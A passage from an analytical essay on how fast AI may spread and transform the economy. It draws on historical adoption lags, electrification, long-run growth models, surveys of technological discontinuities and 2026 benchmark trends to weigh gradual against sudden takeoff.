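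The measured lag also depends on the invention date chosen. Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies, including electric cars. They date electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although people were driving them in the 1890s. Even from 1973, the average lag was 37 years. For solar power, dated from 1954, it was 56 years, compared with 2 years for fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks. A recent invention doesn't necessarily spread fast, especially if it is expensive at first or needs a lot of new equipment.

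For AI, the lag could start with the first trainable neural networks in the 1950s or with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Most claims that AI has spread at record speed use the later date.

### Arrival became more equal and use less equal

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017 manuscript, published in 2018), Comin and Mestieri estimated adoption lags and intensity of use together for 25 technologies in 139 countries. The average lag was 42 years. Non-Western countries used technologies at 47% of the Western intensity on average, with Japan and Australia counted as Western.

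| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag | Average intensity relative to the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines (spindles) | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

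For each year later that a technology was invented, its adoption lag was about 1.1% shorter outside the West and 0.8% shorter in it, so the difference between rich and poor countries narrowed. Intensity of use outside the West fell relative to the West by 0.5% per year of invention, but far from steadily. The invention date explains only 11% of the variation in intensity, and the gap is smaller for the internet than for cars. Comin and Mestieri also considered a single drop around 1860, but a steady decline fitted slightly better.

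The widening gap is compatible with an earlier finding by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito that countries converge in their use of a typical technology by about 4% a year, which would halve a gap in 17 years. In the invented example, C gains on A because its only disadvantage was a late start, while B never gains on A. Newer technologies reach poor countries sooner, but the gap that remains after the latecomers have caught up is larger.

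Comin and Mestieri then put their estimates into a model of economic growth. Western income per head was about twice that of other countries in 1820 and about seven times as high in 2000. They put the increase in this ratio at 3.9-fold, and their model produces a 2.95-fold increase, about 75% as large. In the model, differences in adoption lags account for half of the 19th-century divergence. In the 20th century, shrinking lags narrowed the income gap, but differences in intensity widened it by more. If intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial levels, the income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

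The estimate of intensity includes everything that reduces the use of a technology once it has arrived, such as taxes, poor roads or a lack of credit, so it doesn't show that light use caused 75% of the gap. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why intensity diverged.

In their model, progress at the frontier speeds up tenfold in a single step in 1765, from a rate that raises incomes by 0.2% a year to one that raises them by 2%. Yet Western incomes don't start to accelerate until about 1830, and their growth doesn't reach 2% until 1900. The step is an assumption, so the model isn't evidence that the frontier really jumped. But it shows that slow diffusion can hide a jump, so smooth income growth is weak evidence against one.

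The gap in intensity may have closed for the newest technologies. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use 4G networks at 135% of the intensity of advanced economies. However, their data on mobile networks count everyone who lives within range of a signal, including people without phones, so the gap in actual use could still be large.

### Why electric factories took 40 years

A technology can take decades to come into wide use even in the country that leads in it, and differences between countries can't explain that delay. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. But the economic historian Paul David (1990) reports that in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories, and 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly another two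 decades to reach 50%.

A steam-powered factory usually had one big engine that drove every machine through belts running at the same speed, so builders stacked the workshops on several floors around the engine. When owners first switched to electricity, they replaced the engine but kept the belts. In the 1920s, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, factories started to adopt "unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, spread out on a single floor and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Most of the benefit came from this new layout, and the old buildings were a poor fit for it.

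David's main explanation for the delay is that the old factories still worked. The following invented costs show why that matters:

| Choice | Running costs a year | Cost of new plant a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old steam factory | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Build a new electric factory | 80 | 30 | 110 |
| Build a new steam factory | 100 | 30 | 130 |

Factory owners will choose electricity when they build from scratch, but they will keep an existing steam factory until it wears out. If factories last 30 years and wear out at an even rate, half will still run on steam after 15 years, even though every owner knows electricity is better.

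In the same example, if the running costs of an electric factory fall below 70, its total costs fall below 100, and every owner of a working steam factory gains by scrapping it immediately. A steady fall in costs can therefore lead to years of slow replacement followed by a sudden switch.

When David wrote, companies had bought many computers, but economists could see little effect on productivity. He used the electric motor to argue that the effect might still come. US productivity growth picked up in the later 1990s but slowed again in the following decade. Sceptics replied that electrification and computing had little in common, though a later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, offers further evidence against that view. Electricity is only one case, and people cite it because the delay was long, so it can't show that such a delay is typical.

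### The case for AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A new AI method or ability has little economic effect until somebody turns it into a useful product.
2. People and firms then have to try the product, learn when to trust it and reorganize their work around it.
3. These later stages depend on training, management and regulation, which don't speed up just because the invention came quickly.
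4. With earlier technologies of similar importance, they took decades.
5. AI will therefore transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve fast.

In slides based on the joint paper *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades" and recommends that governments promote diffusion. The paper's title compares AI to things like electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

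Of these steps, arrival has the weakest support in the adoption data. The trend that Comin and Mestieri estimated implies that a technology invented in 2022 would take about eight years to reach a Western country and nine to reach others. But by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's launch, people in more than 150 countries were using Claude, Anthropic's AI system. The internet also arrived faster than the trend implied, so technologies that spread as software may follow a different one.

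They are stronger on intensity of use, because a technology can reach almost every country and still be little used in most of them for a century. The history of the electric motor also shows that firms may have to rebuild before they get most of the benefit. But both sets of evidence cover only technologies that eventually caught on, and including the failures would make the average look even slower.

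AI researchers also seem to expect a long delay. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, describes a 2023 survey. The median dates were 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. A year earlier, they were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years. Because the answers changed so much in one year, they are weak evidence for the length of the delay.

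### Reasons why AI might spread faster

One objection is that AI needs little new equipment. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) write in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that AI runs on existing digital infrastructure, and that people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training. By contrast, electricity took over 30 years to spread from cities to farm households, and personal computers took about 20 years to reach most American homes after the first mass-market model came out in 1981. They add that the internet took around five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two. Those five years must start in the 1990s, because hardly anyone outside universities and government could connect to the internet in 1983, the date that Comin and Mestieri use for it.

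Existing infrastructure is a good explanation for AI's fast arrival, since people can use a chatbot on the phones and internet connections they already have. But those took decades to spread, and AI is still slow to reach a village without a reliable connection. Infrastructure was also only part of what delayed factories in adopting electricity. They could buy electric power long before they changed their layout, and the closest equivalent to that layout for AI is the way a company divides up its work and keeps its records.

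AI might also help people adopt it, an idea that Appel and colleagues credit to the economist Anton Korinek. In the past, skilled workers figured out how to use new technologies in unfamiliar settings, but AI may be able to do some of that itself. For example, an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's records, or teach the staff to use it.

How much AI can speed up adoption depends on what is holding a company back. If the company lacks expertise, AI could shorten the delay a great deal. AI can do less about a regulator who has to approve a change, a contract that runs for three more years or a manager who would lose a department. Appel and colleagues suggest that complex work requires giving AI the right information, and that some firms may first need to make costly changes to their data and organization. An AI could collect this information if it is scattered across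 files, but not if it exists only in employees' memories.

Their data also suggest a difference from the electric factory. Business customers paid little attention to price, and the tasks they used AI for most often tended to cost more than less common ones. If cost isn't the main obstacle, cheaper AI won't speed up adoption much, but more capable AI might.

Other critics dispute the comparison itself. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's impacts may be gradual at first, but says this wouldn't show that AI is continuous with past technologies. The logic is right, since ice warms gradually before it melts, and in Comin and Mestieri's model a sudden change has gradual effects. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* objects that even the Industrial Revolution may be too small a comparison if machines replace mental as well as physical labor.

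That objection is strongest for AI that can do nearly everything a person can. The slow stages in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument are slow largely because people carry them out. A company founded around such an AI would have no staff to retrain and no old layout to replace, like a factory owner who builds from scratch. It could quickly take customers from existing companies that were slow to change. How fast this happened would depend on how easily new firms could enter a market, which differs a lot between software and hospitals.

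### Slow transitions can still do harm

*If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that past transitions hurt most of the people who lived through them, although a gradual transition would give people time to adapt. For about ten thousand years after the invention of farming, people had more food in total but worse health and shorter lives. In 19th-century Britain, factories brought jobs and cheaper goods, but also pollution and disease, and deaths rose in the growing towns.

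The evidence in the essay is uneven. Its writer says that farming and industry inspired the argument, so they can't also test it. To find other cases, the writer asked ChatGPT for the five largest technological transformations. When asked neutrally about their early effects, ChatGPT listed benefits. The writer then asked an admittedly leading question, whether there was a plausible case that each had harmed most of those affected, and ChatGPT made such a case for all five. The writer also names exceptions, such as vaccines and modern sanitation, which helped people almost at once. One commenter pointed out that big cities had been unhealthy since Roman times and that child labour was nothing new, so industry may have continued some older harms.

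The two main cases, farming and industry, show that a slow change in the averages can still be harsh for individuals. The essay guesses that the harmful period is getting shorter, from 10,000 years for farming to about 100 for industry, and that it might last about a year for AI. Two cases are far too few to establish such a trend. If the guess is right, though, AI would cause harm faster than governments normally pass laws. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable, this problem would largely not arise.

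### What counts as using AI

Both sides can find support in the current figures because "adoption" can mean trying a chatbot once, using one every day, or working for a company that has reorganized itself around AI.

| What people measure | Result |
|---|---|
| US employees who report using AI at work | 20% in 2023, 40% in 2025 |
| US firms that report using AI | About 18% in November 2025, 22% in July 2026 |
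| Conversations on Claude's website in which the user hands over a whole task | 27% in late 2024, 39% in August 2025 |
| Business use through Anthropic's programming interface that automates a task | 77% in August 2025 |

The employee figures come from a Gallup survey cited by Appel and colleagues, and the firm figures come from the US Census Bureau, which asked the same question both times. The two surveys are compatible because employees can use AI without their employer reporting it, and a firm with one worker counts as much in the Census survey as a firm with 100,000.

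Neither survey measures how much work people do with AI. If 40% of employees used it for an average of 5% of their working time, AI would be involved in only 2% of all working time. David's figure for electric motors is closer to a measure of the amount of use, because it is a share of all the power that factories used. The share of factories with at least one electric motor would have been higher and made electrification look faster.

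The last two rows in the table come from Anthropic's own data and describe how existing customers use one product. Many companies may not be customers. Judging by the 77% figure, firms that connect AI to their own software seem to do so mostly to automate tasks, but the figure doesn't measure how many firms have done this. Part of the rise from 27% to 39% also comes from a change in the AI model that Anthropic uses to classify conversations. When the company reran the new data with the older model, it found a smaller but still significant rise.

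None of these figures measures how many firms have reorganized their work, the change that mattered most with electricity. A firm that uses AI to write the same reports with the same staff is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the belts.

The Census figures give some idea of the speed of adoption, but two points fit many different futures. The table extends them in three ways:

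| Assumption | July 2028 | July 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 6 points a year | 34% | 52% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | 37% | 65% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 40% | 32% | 38% |

The three paths differ by only five points in 2028, but by 27 points in 2031. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, since the true rise over the eight months could be between about three and five points. On the faster S-curve, AI would take about eight years to go from 5% of firms to 50%, compared with two decades for the electric motor's share of factory power, although the AI figure includes firms that barely use AI.

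### Where people use AI

AI use also differs greatly between countries. Appel and colleagues divide each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A result of 1 means the two shares are equal.

| Country | Use relative to working-age population |
|---|---|
| Israel | 7.0 |
| Singapore | 4.6 |
| South Korea | 3.7 |
| Canada | 2.9 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
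| Nigeria | 0.2 |

A working-age person in Singapore uses Claude about 17 times as much as one in India and 23 times as much as one in Nigeria. Use is also narrower in poorer countries. In India, over half of use is for programming, compared with about a third worldwide.

This resembles the older pattern, in which technology arrives almost everywhere but people in rich countries use it far more. But these figures are for a single month in 2025 and, unlike Comin and Mestieri's, don't adjust for income. It will take several more years of data to tell whether India is catching up, like country C in the invented example, or never will, like country B. The figures also cover only Claude. People in some countries may prefer a rival product, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the figures don't measure AI use there.

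Within the United States, Utah's share of use was 3.78 times its share of the population. That ratio was almost as high as Washington, DC's and higher than that of California, where many AI companies are based. Being close to the inventors may therefore matter less for AI than it did for machines that needed engineers to install and repair them.

These data all track how AI spreads through whole economies. That is the right measure for jobs and living standards, but it is less useful for the dispute over takeoff. An AI company can use a new system in its own research on the day it works, without waiting for hospitals, schools or other firms to adopt it. If this sped up AI research, the most advanced systems could improve very fast while surveys of ordinary firms still showed a gain of a few points a year. Slow diffusion would protect people from a sudden takeoff only if the company could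 not keep going without the rest of the economy, for example because it needed others to build its chips and power stations or to pay for them.

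## Long-run series and surveys of technological jumps

The dispute over takeoff depends mainly on how the technological frontier moves, and accounts of contact between societies do not settle that. Two other kinds of research address it more directly. Economists have estimated world output over many thousands of years, and researchers interested in AI have counted how often progress jumped in the histories of individual technologies.

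### Hanson's growth eras

Behind Robin Hanson's argument about early movers is a statistical model, which Hanson (1998) set out in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* and later revised. It treats world output as the sum of several parts, each of which grows at its own constant rate:

output = A₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + A₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + A₃ × 2^(t/D₃)

Here t is the time in years, D is the number of years a part takes to double, and A is its size when t is zero. The part that doubles fastest eventually outgrows the rest, however small it was at first. Suppose that an economy doubles every 900 years, except for a new sector that makes up 0.1% of it and doubles every 15 years:

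| Years passed | New sector's share | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.08% a year |
| 51 | 1% | 0.12% a year |
| 104 | 10% | 0.5% a year |
| 152 | 50% | 2.4% a year |
| 200 | 90% | 4.3% a year |

Little seems to happen for a century, and then growth rises about eightfold over the next century. Each sector grows at a constant rate throughout, so an economy can accelerate sharply without a jump in any of its parts.

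Hanson fitted his model to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. His preferred version combines an old part x and a new part y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch more abrupt, and an a near zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson suggests that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other.

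He used rounder figures in a later essay, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*:

| Era | Doubling time in the fitted model | Doubling time in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 250,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | About 900 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 15 years |

In the essay, growth speeds up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Each switch takes less time than one doubling took in the era before it. Farming took over within a few thousand years and industry within a few centuries.

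If growth sped up by 60 to 250 times again, a doubling time of 15 years would shrink to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's forecast of a week to a month fits the older model's doubling time of 6.3 years, which is equivalent to growth of almost 12% a year. The world economy has never come near that rate, and between 2000 and 2019 it grew by less than 4% a year.

Hanson also tested the model by fitting it only to data from before 1900. A plain sum of four parts predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the 20th century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred version predicted only 22-fold. This tests predictions of growth within an era, not of when the next era will begin. To estimate that date, Hanson counted how many times the economy doubled in each era. The hunting economy doubled nine times and the farming economy seven. The industrial economy had already doubled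 ten times, so a new era would be overdue. When he instead used the 16 doublings of animal brain size before humans, the date moved to about 2075. Human history contains only two earlier switches, which limits the evidence. In the version of December 2000, Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new era within a century.

### One accelerating curve

The economist David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a single curve to the same kind of data. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, it has this form:

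growth rate = s × output^B

If B is zero, the economy grows at a constant rate. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, for example because more people have more ideas that everyone can copy. Roodman estimates B at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. World output took 19 years to double up to 2019. If the following doublings took 13, 9, 6 years and so on, the infinite series would total 41 years, and output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model gives an earlier median date, 2047, partly because the economy has recently grown more slowly than his curve implies.

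Output can't become infinite, so Roodman takes the result only as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest and could either speed up greatly or collapse. Similar curves have predicted dates poorly. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has since slowed to about 1% a year.

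Hanson found that the best simple accelerating curve missed his data by 10% on average, compared with 1.8% for a sum of four exponentials. But the sum has eight adjustable parameters and the accelerating curve has about three, so the sum should fit better even if the accelerating curve is the right description.

The choice of curve also determines where the breaks fall. On Roodman's curve, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are gentle fluctuations around one long trend. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) argues that productivity rises by equal amounts instead of equal percentages, and that the amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) adds that professional forecasts fit this view better too. If productivity rises from 100 to 200 in equal steps over 50 years, its growth rate falls from 2% to 1%, which looks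 like a slowdown only to an economist who expects constant percentage growth.

### What the early numbers rest on

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) examines the evidence for economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the world economy since the beginning of farming. Garfinkel found very little support for it. Nobody counted the world's population or measured its output in 5000 BC, and as far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

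Other long series don't provide much of an independent check. Kremer took most of his population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). The economist Bradford DeLong used the same figures to estimate world output, and Hanson used DeLong's series, replacing only the estimates from before 10,000 BC. According to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (What We Owe the Future, 2023), Angus Maddison's estimates for before 1500 also draw heavily on the atlas. This is Galton's problem again, since series that look independent repeat many of the same guesses. McEvedy and Jones joked that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." They often inferred a country's population from their view of its economy, so using their populations to measure economic growth is partly circular.

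Paul Christiano, who replied to Garfinkel at length, accepted much of this criticism and showed that the evidence for acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for AD 1. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, growth at that rate would have multiplied it about 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years. That is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the usual figure for AD 1 is too low and the population only doubled by 1500, that rate gives about 100-fold growth over the same 10,000 years. This is much more plausible, and it removes most of the evidence for acceleration between the two revolutions.

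Garfinkel also estimated the equivalent of Roodman's B for population up to 1700 and got a range from about −0.2 to 0.5. These data are consistent with both constant growth and considerable acceleration.

Garfinkel calls Hanson's series of exponentials the "neatest alternative" to continuous acceleration. He finds it plausible that industrial societies grow faster because they differ in many ways at once, including energy sources, schooling, finance and organized research. Christiano replies that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely unless something made them all change together. He thinks the period since 1500, which has the best data, shows continuous acceleration. Garfinkel doubts that this period can settle the matter, because a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same. His criticism weakens Kremer's claim without establishing Hanson's, because the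 data are also too poor to show that farming societies kept to a 900-year doubling time.

### The two revolutions at close range

Better records have made the industrial revolution look more gradual. In the 1960s Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British output per head grew by 1.08% a year from 1780 to 1801 and by 1.61% from 1801 to 1831. In the 1980s the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised such figures sharply downwards. Crafts put growth at 0.35% and 0.52% for the same periods, about a third of the earlier estimates. He also estimated growth of 0.31% a year for 1700–60, so output per head grew about as much in the 30 years after 1801 as it had in 50 years in the early 18th century.

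A large part of the correction concerned cotton, which grew very fast but had too much weight in the older indexes of industrial output. An industry that grows by 10% a year and makes up 5% of the economy adds half a percentage point to total growth, but it seems to add one and a half points if a statistician wrongly gives it a weight of 15%. Critics of Crafts and Harley, such as Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson, objected that national averages hide how much changed in particular regions and trades. Both sides can be right, because a small sector can change a great deal before it noticeably affects the total, as in Hanson's model.

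The new evidence on the switch to farming comes from ancient DNA, which geneticists have used over the past 15 years or so to compare Europe's last foragers with its first farmers. In much of Europe, early farmers got most of their ancestry from people from Anatolia, in modern Turkey, and only a small part from local foragers. In Britain, farming arrived around 4000 BC with newcomers who largely replaced the existing population. In the eastern Baltic, however, foragers seem to have taken up pottery and some farming with few migrants among them.

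A European valley could therefore switch from hunting to farming within a few generations because different people moved in. Such a switch is poor evidence that foragers took up farming fast, and the migration weakens Hanson's assumption that farming spread as neighbours learned it. Farming also developed and spread gradually. People in the Near East took thousands of years to domesticate their main crops and animals, and farming took about another 2,500 years to spread from Greece to Britain.

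### Counting jumps in years

Economy-wide averages can also hide jumps in individual technologies. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such jumps in 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials superconduct.

The method is simple once the researchers have chosen a trend. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and is now 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of earlier progress but took only five, so the new value is 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It also judges whether a discontinuity is robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new value well outside any plausible continuation.

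Ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust:

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| Steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
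| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

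Frontier jumps do happen, but several of these mattered less than their size suggests. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports that the first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. A ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds, and the size of its discontinuity depends on which past trend is extended. The jump represents 400 years of progress at a constant rate, but only 11 or 13 years if one assumes that growth would keep accelerating, as it had for British warships. Nuclear weapons were important, yet AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

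AI Impacts found at least one discontinuity of ten years or more in 13 of 16 trends for a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, but in only two of six trends closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. This fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother on whatever people are trying to improve, although the groups are small. Even in these 38 trends, large robust discontinuities accounted for only 14% of total progress on average.

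Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large robust discontinuity. AI Impacts says this is not a base rate for technology in general, because its researchers picked trends they expected to contain large jumps. They consider it at best a loose upper bound. They may also have missed jumps in the trends they covered only for short periods.

### The first flight across the Atlantic

The transatlantic flight of 1919 shows how steady progress can produce a large discontinuity. John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in a converted bomber at an average of 106 knots. The fastest liners averaged about 26 knots, and the speed record for crossings had been rising by only about 0.2 knots a year. At that rate, the extra 80 knots would have taken about 350 years.

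The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 26 knots. Grace notes that if it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes improved in both speed and range over the next 16 years, but the gains in speed did not count towards the Atlantic crossing record until the range was sufficient, when they all counted at once. In the general airspeed record, the first discontinuity of at least ten years that AI Impacts found was in 1956.

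Anyone who knew the threshold could have predicted some of these jumps. A missile that coasts for most of its flight can cross an ocean only if it travels very fast. Grace notes that someone watching rockets improve in the 1950s could have predicted that weapons would cross the Atlantic far faster once rockets had the range.

### Fifty technologies from a list

The forecaster Nuño Sempere wanted a sample of technologies that nobody had chosen for their jumps. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, including candles, condoms, roller coasters, aviation and nuclear power. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the discontinuities as big, equal to 24% of the 50 technologies.

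If a third of those 12 met AI Impacts' standard for a large robust discontinuity, the rate would be 8%, which he rounds to about 10%. For AI he raised this to 30%, partly because he thought the language model GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity. He admits that this adjustment wasn't principled.

Sempere's sample is fairer than AI Impacts', but his judgments are rougher. He relied mostly on Wikipedia and suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him find too many. His 12 big cases include the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern computer chips possible. Rohin Shah objected that early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they later replaced, and that their advantages took years of further work to realize.

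Shah thought 24% reasonable for a big discontinuity at some point in the history of a field. For AI he went to well below 5%, leaving aside the chance that his whole way of thinking was wrong. He gave several reasons:

- Sempere's figure covers a technology's whole history, whereas the takeoff debate is about a jump near human-level ability.
- People have worked on AI for some 60 years, so they have probably already found many of the easy improvements.
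- Nuclear weapons depended on entirely new physics, and Shah sees nothing comparable in AI.

The point about timing is the strongest. Sempere guessed that if AI ever has a large robust discontinuity, the chance of it happening in any one year is about 2%. That gives 18% over a decade, or 5.5% after multiplying by his 30% chance that AI ever has one. Much of the difference between Sempere's figures and Shah's therefore comes from the different periods they cover.

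The absence of new physics is weaker evidence against a jump in AI. Only two of AI Impacts' ten events, nuclear weapons and the superconductor, followed a major change in basic science. If the chance of a jump is 5%, and 80% of jumps happen without such a change, then learning that AI involves no new physics lowers the estimate only to about 4%, even if new physics always comes with a jump. Thresholds played a part in at least three of the ten events, so it would be more useful to know whether AI has one.

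A commenter on Sempere's post doubted the value of the exercise and asked whether progress in large ships was "continuous" from the Aztecs' perspective. It was not, but the Aztecs' surprise is not evidence of whether the world's most advanced ships had improved suddenly or gradually.

### Can other fields predict this one?

Shah and Rob Bensinger disagreed about whether such lists should count as evidence at all. Bensinger argued that whether people find an outcome impressive does not affect the physics. To estimate what the first bomb able to destroy a city would do, he said, one should study how bombs and cities work and spend little or no time on the first steam engine or telescope. He compared using a general base rate to standing in a bookshop and worrying that it may not have a book because most shops don't sell books. For AI, he thought the effect of human intelligence on the world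 was a better guide than the record of unrelated inventions.

Shah thought that patterns in other fields were evidence even if nobody knew their cause. As an example, Shah imagined someone in 1800 who hears that new physics will one day make it possible to destroy a city, and who wonders whether the first such bomb might destroy the whole Earth. If one in 20 past technologies had a comparably extreme effect, Shah argued, that person should start with a probability of about 5% and adjust it after learning more about the bomb. Bensinger thought that the history of boats and buildings was negligible evidence on such a question.

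They would disagree less if they agreed on how AI works. Shah accepted that new physics would be a reason to move away from the base rate, but he stayed close to the base rate for AI because he saw no reason to think the human brain was fundamentally different from existing neural networks. In practice, people have to rely on base rates when they lack a detailed theory of intelligence.

Researchers may be able to identify Shah's unknown cause. If Christiano is right that valuable inventions attract enough people to find the smaller steps first, jumps should be rarer in crowded fields where partial success is valuable. Researchers could check this in a sample like Sempere's. If the explanation held up, it would apply to AI as long as many groups compete and weaker systems remain useful. It would apply less if one group kept an important method secret or if the most dangerous abilities had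 no commercial value.

### Two measures of AI progress in 2026

How sudden recent AI progress looks depends heavily on the choice of measure. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best AI system scored 0.5% when the test launched in March. The foundation later posted scores of 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

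Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the best score on the index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra. Epoch had estimated that the best score rose by 14 points a year over the previous two years, and that trend would have given a score of about 165. By AI Impacts' method, Astra was about seven weeks ahead of the trend.

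Progress on this index could still have been fast, because AI Impacts' thresholds are very demanding when a technology is already improving quickly. Even a moderate discontinuity, ten years of progress at once, would be a jump of 140 points, more than three times the whole gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Astra. A change could therefore transform the world without meeting the thresholds. Epoch also estimates that the index began rising almost twice as fast in 2024, so a constant slope since then doesn't imply that the slope was the same before.

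The scores on ARC-AGI-3 started too close to zero to give an earlier trend. Even the later points look different on different scales:

| Date in 2026 | Score | Score divided by the distance left to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 24 July | 30.2% | 0.43 |
| 3 September | 62.7% | 1.68 |

The score rose by six or seven points a month until July and by about 24 points a month afterwards. The ratio in the last column multiplied by roughly 2.5 to 3 each month in both periods, as it would on an S-curve. Three scores are too few to show which description is better. The scores also depend on the software around the model. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% using OpenAI's own tools for managing working memory, but ARC Prize treats the 62.7% from its standard setup as the fair comparison.

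A threshold could explain why scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply while Epoch's index rose steadily. If solving a game takes 20 correct steps in a row, a system that gets each step right 77% of the time solves about 0.5% of games. At 94% it solves about 30%, and at 98% about two-thirds. As with the aeroplanes, the underlying skill can improve continuously while the result people care about goes from almost nothing to most of the possible score. An observer who knew how many steps a dangerous task required could use the steady trend to estimate when AI would be able to do it, but nobody knows that number for most such tasks.
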